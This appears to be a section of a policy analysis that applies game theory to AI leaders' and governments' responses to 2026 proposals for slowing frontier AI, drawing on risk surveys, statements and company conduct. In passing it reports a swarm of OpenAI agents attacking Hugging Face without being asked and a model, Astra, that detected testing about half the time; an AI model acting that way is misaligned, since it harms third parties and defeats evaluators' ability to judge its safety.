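Between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT launched, researchers brought their forecasts for human-level AI forward by thirteen years, but their average estimate of extinction risk rose by only half a percentage point. Faster progress apparently didn't make the average researcher much more afraid. Only 149 people answered the risk question in 2022, though, so the survey could have missed a change of two or three points.

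The doubling of the median in 2024 overstates how much people's answers changed. People usually answer such questions in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them say 10% or more. In 2023, between 41% and 51% already did, depending on the wording, so an increase of a few percentage points in that share could have doubled the median.

By contrast, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the average probability researchers gave to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. The share who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. These surveys also compare different groups of people, so they can't show how many individuals changed their minds or whether increases and decreases cancelled out.

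The wording of a question can change people's estimates of AI risk. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of human extinction or severe disempowerment from future AI advances. A separate group gave a median of 10% when asked about the same outcome from people's inability to control advanced AI, even though this is one way the first outcome could happen and so can't be more likely. AI Impacts' paper also cites an extreme example from Karger and colleagues (2023), whose college-educated participants gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how they were asked, and were much lower when participants first saw the odds of other unlikely events.

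Wording could therefore account for the few percentage points that separate an unconditional racer from a reluctant one in the model. The kind of disaster matters too. NDTV describes a report from the MIT AI Risk Initiative in which more than 270 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% without further safeguards. They counted more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. An executive could accept that estimate and still want to race, because $100 billion is small compared with what she expects AI to earn. Asking people directly about a treaty is therefore more reliable than inferring their preferences from the probability they give for disaster.

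In the 2023 survey, people who had thought longer about AI risk tended to give higher estimates of it. Reflection may have increased their concern, but people who were already worried also had more reason to think about the subject. Many of their colleagues would be hard to persuade. AI Impacts asked 671 researchers, and 55% said that concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

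A persuasion trial would have to question the same people before and after they heard the arguments, and it should count how many switch from Future A to Future B. The average change in risk estimates would be a poor measure of success. Suppose half the participants put the risk at 0.1% and half at 20%. If an argument raised the higher estimates to 30%, the average would rise by five percentage points, but in the model those participants already wanted a halt. A tenfold increase in the lower estimates, to 1%, would raise the average by less than half a point and still leave those participants in Deadlock.

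## Public positions and conduct when a slowdown was proposed in 2026

From July to December 2026, the heads of AI companies and governments had to respond to actual proposals for slowing AI down. Their responses are valuable because several of them could accept or block an agreement. But nobody asked them both halves of the treaty question, and they all knew that rivals, investors and regulators were listening.

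### What the proposals asked for

In July, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that their companies could be close to automating AI research, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development, but did not yet ask for a slowdown itself. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list of signatories on 28 July as *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*. Of the 1,134 people who had signed by then, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta.

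Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a fuller proposal on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

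On 30 November Amodei followed this with an outline for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that a much more capable model would be barred from working on its successors for its first 60 to 90 days, except on safety. Regulators could also block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

Others asked for more. Susan Rice, a national security adviser under President Obama, called for a negotiated freeze with China, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the United States should pause first and negotiate afterwards.

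| Proposal | What would change | What it requires of rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Governments develop the tools for a slowdown | Nothing yet |
| Amodei's first step | Outside evaluators work inside the company | Nothing |
| Amodei's law | New models wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build successors, and must meet safety thresholds | Every American frontier company complies |
| Rice's freeze | Training and release of new models stop until both countries can ensure human control | China stops too |
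| Lifland's pause | AI research stops while the United States seeks a deal | Nothing at first, but research resumes if China is determined to race |

An actor can reject one of these and accept another, so it isn't enough to know that someone was "against the slowdown".

### Endorsers who want a slower race, not a halt

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed Amodei within days. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit independent evaluators too. Musk, who had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, wrote "Dario is right." Nadella wanted mechanisms "to make this more than just talk".

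Altman had supported pacing since July. He told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the employees' letter and that pacing was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If he was right, no important actor is in Deadlock over pacing.

Accelerationists can also support pacing. Rao's *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) is subtitled "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Anyone who believes this can prefer mutual restraint to an all-out race because they want AI to advance quickly.

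Amodei had not asked for a halt, so agreeing with him did not mean endorsing one. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting model training or technical progress. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* quotes Altman making the same distinction: "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'."

Amodei was more explicit in November, when he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. A treaty that bound China would remove the first reason but not the other two. So Amodei, the best-known advocate of a slowdown, may prefer the race to a worldwide halt.

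In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi noticed this gap and wanted Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties, which is close to the treaty question. He presumed Amodei would still say no. But he also read the passage about authoritarian states as referring to a pause without China, and Amodei may have meant only that kind of pause.

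If Amodei does oppose a worldwide halt, his position resembles that of the low-risk racer in the earlier model. He thinks that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but he promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, so evidence of danger could change his mind. Some of his staff are more worried. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on making Anthropic's systems safe, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than one in ten. In the earlier model, that estimate makes the game a stag hunt.

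### Smaller developers and the danger of locking in the leaders

Many companies behind the frontier objected that a freeze would keep them behind. David Bellamy, a researcher at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, told NPR that whoever had the strongest model at the time of a freeze would dominate the market. He estimated that his institute's model was about six months behind the leaders. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said that a "blanket, privately coordinated slowdown" would entrench the labs with the most computing power and money. Perplexity, another AI company, was suspicious of any firm seeking regulation that would protect its own market position.

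These companies would lose under the terms of a freeze, but they might still prefer some other form of restraint to a race. A follower with the payoffs used earlier (W = 10, L = −2, D = −90), a 2% estimate of the risk and a 30% chance of winning an all-out race has a payoff of about −0.23 from mutual racing. If a freeze would leave it stuck behind the leaders, with a payoff of −3, it refuses and is in Deadlock over that freeze. With the same beliefs about AI, it would sign a treaty that let followers catch up first, so that its payoff from restraint was 0.

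Amodei's outline for a law partly meets this objection because it would exempt all but frontier companies. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam raises the new objection that rules aimed only at labs with large legal teams would let those labs write the rules and shut others out. Le Pogam doesn't speak for Cohere or Perplexity, so his objection doesn't show how they would react to the exemption. Their reaction would be better evidence than their response to the September essay.

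Some critics questioned Amodei's motives without taking a position on restraint. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, called pacing a "ninja move", according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026). Jack Dorsey, who heads the payments company Block, opposed limits that the leading labs negotiated among themselves but supported independent evaluations, so he at least is not in Deadlock over every kind of restraint.

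Competition law gave companies another reason to hesitate. Four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. Amodei had asked for a legal waiver for this kind of coordination, while Altman said the companies could begin without one.

### Chinese researchers and officials

Chinese researchers raised much the same complaint as Cohere. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) quotes Zhang Xuanming, who works on Alibaba's Qwen models, as saying that a pause is workable for people who already have resources but not for those still building their careers. Ronny He, an engineer at the Shanghai company MiniMax, asked why the Americans always got to define the game and then change its rules.

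Chinese developers had reason to distrust the terms. Amodei's September essay also asked Washington to tighten controls on chip exports to China and to stop Chinese companies from training on the output of American models. He predicted these measures would significantly widen the American lead over the next three to five years. A Chinese developer could want mutual restraint and still refuse a package meant to leave it further behind.

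State media treated the proposal as part of a plan to contain China. In the state-run Global Times, the telecom analyst Ma Jihua said that companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". That is T, the outcome players rank first in both the prisoner's dilemma and Deadlock, so his remark fits either game. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, condemned fear-mongering and "vicious competition" and called for all parties to develop AI jointly. According to Exame, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described AI as the main arena of great-power rivalry but also wanted strong safety frameworks and global governance. None of these statements rules out a treaty on terms that Beijing considers equal.

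### American officials who cite China

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies held accountable but thought staying ahead was important, according to Global Times, citing Reuters. Reluctant racers also give these reasons for not stopping alone (P > S). Johnson also said that AI companies could regulate themselves, so he may have other reasons to object to rules.

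ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the factual claim behind this objection. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans' work so closely. By this account, limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it, and holding back releases might even widen it. An official whose only objection is China should welcome this analysis, so one who accepts it and remains just as eager to race probably had another reason.

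President Trump gave two reasons against a slowdown. The first was again about China. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, he said that the United States was leading and that "whoever wins AI, wins". The second was that the fear that AI could destroy the world is a "hoax". Someone who believes this has reason to refuse a treaty even if China is sure to keep it.

### Who rejects restraint on any terms

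Trump's remarks about risk make him the clearest candidate for a Deadlock player among people with the power to block an agreement. They are not conclusive, because he never said how he would respond to a reliable offer of mutual restraint from Beijing. After he met Xi Jinping in September, Reuters reported that the United States had announced a channel for AI incidents and further talks, with the next exchange due by November. Even a Deadlock player could want such a channel, because it makes racing a little safer without slowing it, though it fits poorly with the claim that the danger is a hoax.

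Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, also came close to rejecting a slowdown outright. When Trump complained by telephone that a slowdown would help China and his political opponents, Huang told him, "We're not going to let that happen, sir." Huang was on stage, speaking to a president whose export rules affect his sales, so politeness may partly explain his reply. Asianet Newsable groups Hock Tan of Broadcom with the sceptics, but he said only that the debate had not changed his forecast of demand for chips, and even someone who badly wanted a halt could make that forecast.

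Andreessen had already rejected any deceleration in his manifesto. A less prominent writer, wolajacy (2026), made the case more fully in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, which holds that never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate risk to human existence. wolajacy argues that a pause would scare off the investment on which progress depends, and that restarting would be difficult. If so, a temporary halt would do most of the harm of a permanent one. This is a real Deadlock position, and better argued than Trump's or Huang's, but wolajacy does not speak for any lab.

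### What companies did while others held back

OpenAI paused training of its Astra model for a little more than two weeks in the summer. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the moment to a yellow flag in motor racing, when every driver must slow down and nobody may overtake. He noted that AI companies had no formal agreement to do the same.

OpenAI then released Astra. According to Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, outside testers had told the company that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe. Astra could detect that it was being tested about half the time. Rodriguez also cites a rule OpenAI adopted in 2025, under which it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. A company that wanted to race whatever its rivals did would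 have little use for requirements that it relaxed only when a rival was less careful. The rule is better evidence than Altman's posts that OpenAI is a reluctant racer, although it also gives the company a convenient excuse.

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, after Hassabis had endorsed a slower pace. Freedom Bunker contrasts this with Anthropic, which had postponed the main training run for its next model from November to January and paused general releases of new frontier models. But Anthropic did not announce its delay until 30 November, so Google could not have been exploiting an announced concession. Most of the work on a model is also done before its release, and holding back a finished model is different from slowing development of the next one. Still, the releases are evidence that Hassabis's endorsement had not changed Google's plans by November.

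Z.ai, a Chinese developer, announced on 13 September that it had raised 33.5 billion yuan, about $5 billion. It set aside 60% of the money for its next model and for a system that could train itself, the kind of work that Amodei most wanted to slow. The fundraising was not a reaction to his essay either, because raising that much money takes longer than a day.

When Anthropic agreed to admit evaluators, Altman, who heads its main rival, responded the same day by promising to do so too, instead of asking for something else. This is how a reluctant racer behaves, but both companies conceded little, because evaluators can observe a race without slowing it. Thezvi also complains that in practice neither company has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised.

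The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence is even weaker evidence. In September, NDTV Profit reported that Trump had signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and that it covered internal controls and outside auditors but was not legally enforceable. Amodei says it advocates steps similar to his own first step. Since it sets no limit on pace, a reluctant racer and an unconditional one could both sign it and continue at the same pace.

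Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was among those who saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown, according to ETV Bharat. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety concerns. If a company can be trusted to hold back its own dangerous model, a treaty adds little, but this example doesn't show what he would do if a rival's model were the dangerous one.

### How costly was Anthropic's delay?

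Amodei considers six weeks a large delay by industry standards because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, and between 12% and 23% of the six to twelve months by which he thinks the Americans usually lead China. These figures assume that starting six weeks late means finishing six weeks late, which may not be true if the company uses the time well.

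Anthropic also barred each new frontier model from research on future models for its first 14 days, again with an exception for safety work. That wait is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one it wants the law to require. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of full self-improvement and dangerous capabilities, in which case the waits would add 84 days in total.

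Investors did not seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading afterward, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. They had been below $83 the week before, so most of the recovery came before the news, and one morning's price is weak evidence of what investors think. Still, a sacrifice is convincing only if it hurts, and a company whose value rises when it slows down has not yet shown that slowing down hurts it.

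Suppliers had more to lose from a slowdown, since chip makers sell to every lab and profit when the labs race, whichever one wins. Several large AI stocks fell by 4% to 8% after Amodei's September essay. Huang's opposition fits the chip makers' interest, so it is less informative than his support for a slowdown would have been.

### Political money and a leaked bill

The companies and their backers also fought over AI in the US congressional elections of November 2026 through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compares the two main networks.

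| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Backers | Andreessen and other technology investors and executives | Amodei, Anthropic and other safety advocates |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spent on the Alex Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

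Bores wrote New York's AI safety law and lost his race for Congress in June. An unconditional racer would spend millions to defeat a candidate who wrote such a law, but so might a donor who dislikes state laws and would accept a national or international rule. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* notes that the network supports candidates who favor a national framework. Political spending is stronger evidence of a donor's position than a post on X because it costs money, but this spending was aimed at domestic regulation.

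Many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats, which makes their high success rate less impressive. Spending on likely winners does more to build goodwill in Congress than to change who is elected. Sledge found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that AI super PACs changed tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to a summary of his analysis in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

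OpenAI's leaders were on both sides. While Altman was calling for a slower pace, the company's president, Greg Brockman, was one of Leading the Future's main backers. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, report that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, mostly to Republican campaigns, and that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million. In September, Brockman backed out of giving the network another $25 million, according to a New York Times report relayed by the Daily Caller News Foundation. He may have changed his mind about regulation, or decided that the committee had become an embarrassment. His motive is hard to determine, as are those of Stassen and the Joint Chiefs in 1955.

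The nearest thing to an internal record is a leaked draft bill that, according to thezvi's *AI #191*, Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. He considers it similar to another bill, the FRONTIER Act, but weaker. He found the company's first explanations unconvincing and Amodei's later response better. Offering lawmakers milder rules in private than it calls for in public may mean that Anthropic wants less restraint than it claims, or that it was trying to write a bill that could pass. Because the draft was written for outsiders, it does not show what Anthropic's executives told one another.

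### Cheap talk in both directions

Most of what company heads said about the slowdown was cheap talk, meaning that they lost nothing by saying it and were not bound by it.

A developer loses little by endorsing a halt it expects never to happen. One that puts the risk at 2% would lose 2.12 from a treaty that replaced mutual racing. If its endorsement raises the chance of that treaty by one percentage point, its expected loss from endorsing is only about 0.02. Goodwill from regulators or new recruits could easily outweigh that. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because they knew it for some responsible practice, and that rival companies grew more interested in the practice once they heard this.

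An endorsement should therefore change an observer's opinion only a little. Suppose half of all company heads are reluctant racers and half are unconditional racers, and that 95% of the reluctant ones and 70% of the unconditional ones would endorse pacing. The chance that an endorser is reluctant is then 58%, up from 50%. An act that requires a sacrifice is stronger evidence. If half of the reluctant racers but only 5% of the unconditional ones would stop training for six months, there would be a 91% chance that someone who stopped was a reluctant racer.

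On the same figures, someone who refuses even to endorse pacing has only a 14% chance of being a reluctant racer. A refusal would then be much more informative than an endorsement, because the person refusing gives up easy praise. This is one reason to take Trump's "hoax" remark seriously. Two thirds of voters told the NBC exit poll in November that AI would do society more harm than good, so denying the danger was not an obvious way to win votes, though it may have pleased donors.

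But a refusal can also be a bargaining move. Suppose a developer that puts the risk at 6% is offered mutual restraint, which is worth 1.64 more to it than mutual racing. If it refuses in the hope of winning terms worth another 1, holding out is worthwhile as long as the chance that the talks collapse is below about 38%. China might hold out for looser chip controls, and smaller developers for exemptions.

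People who are bargaining usually leave a way to reach agreement. Frosst objected to a slowdown that was "blanket" and "privately coordinated", so he might accept a public one with exceptions. Guo asked for openness and inclusion. The people whose positions come closest to Deadlock named no conditions under which they would accept a slowdown, although a skilled negotiator might also hide such conditions at first.

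Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a lab stop its capability research, move the staff to safety and product work, and resume if the pause does not lead others to stop. The lab would lose ground for a limited time, but it would learn more about how its rivals respond than it would from another round of statements. Irving doubts that a conditional promise ("we will stop if you do") would be easier to obtain, because a company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others had met its condition, and companies seldom act on such evidence. A company that intends to race regardless could also make the promise and then claim that the condition was never met.

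### The actors and the games that fit them

In the table, "reluctant racer" covers both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, because the evidence rarely shows whether an actor would race even if others held back. The confidence rating applies to the choice of game, and a low rating means that one clear statement or one act involving a real sacrifice could change that choice.

| Actor | Best-fitting game | Main evidence | Strongest contrary reading | Confidence |
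|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, on pacing | Reluctant racer | Delayed a training run and wants a law that binds rivals | Slower progress protects Anthropic's lead | Moderate |
| Amodei, on a worldwide halt | Deadlock | Calls a pause undesirable, partly for reasons unrelated to China | He meant a pause that China would ignore | Low |
| Altman, on pacing | Reluctant racer | Matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators; OpenAI's safety rules depend on what rivals do | OpenAI released Astra despite the testers' doubts | Moderate |
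| Hassabis, on pacing | Reluctant racer | Proposed a standards body and backed Amodei | Google released four frontier models soon afterwards | Low |
| Musk | Reluctant racer | Signed the 2023 letter and backed Amodei | He kept building AI after signing, and his endorsement was free | Low |
| Nadella, on pacing | Reluctant racer | Asked for mechanisms to enforce a slower pace | His support was free | Low |
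| Zuckerberg | Unclear | Saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown | Meta delayed a model on its own | Very low |
| Cohere, Perplexity, Institute of Foundation Models | Deadlock over a freeze, reluctant racers on better terms | Objected that a freeze protects the leaders | They would find fault with any terms | Low |
| Chinese developers | Same as the smaller Western companies | Objected to Americans' changing the rules; Z.ai raised money to speed up | They expect to win and want no limits | Low |
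| Chinese government | Reluctant racer | Calls for joint governance | It wants American companies to slow down alone | Very low |
| Johnson | Reluctant racer | Says a moratorium would hand China the advantage | He trusts companies to regulate themselves and wants no limits | Low |
| Trump | Deadlock | Calls the danger a hoax | He wants a strong position in talks with Xi | Moderate |
| Huang | Deadlock | Promised Trump to prevent a slowdown; Nvidia gains from racing | He was pleasing a president who controls his exports | Low |
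| Andreessen | Deadlock | Says any deceleration costs lives and funds opponents of strict regulation | His committee accepts light federal rules | Moderate |

The two rows for Amodei are the most important to distinguish. He wants an agreement to slow down, so it would be useful for him to learn that every rival would accept a slower pace. But he might still reject a complete halt even if he were told that every rival, including China, would accept it.
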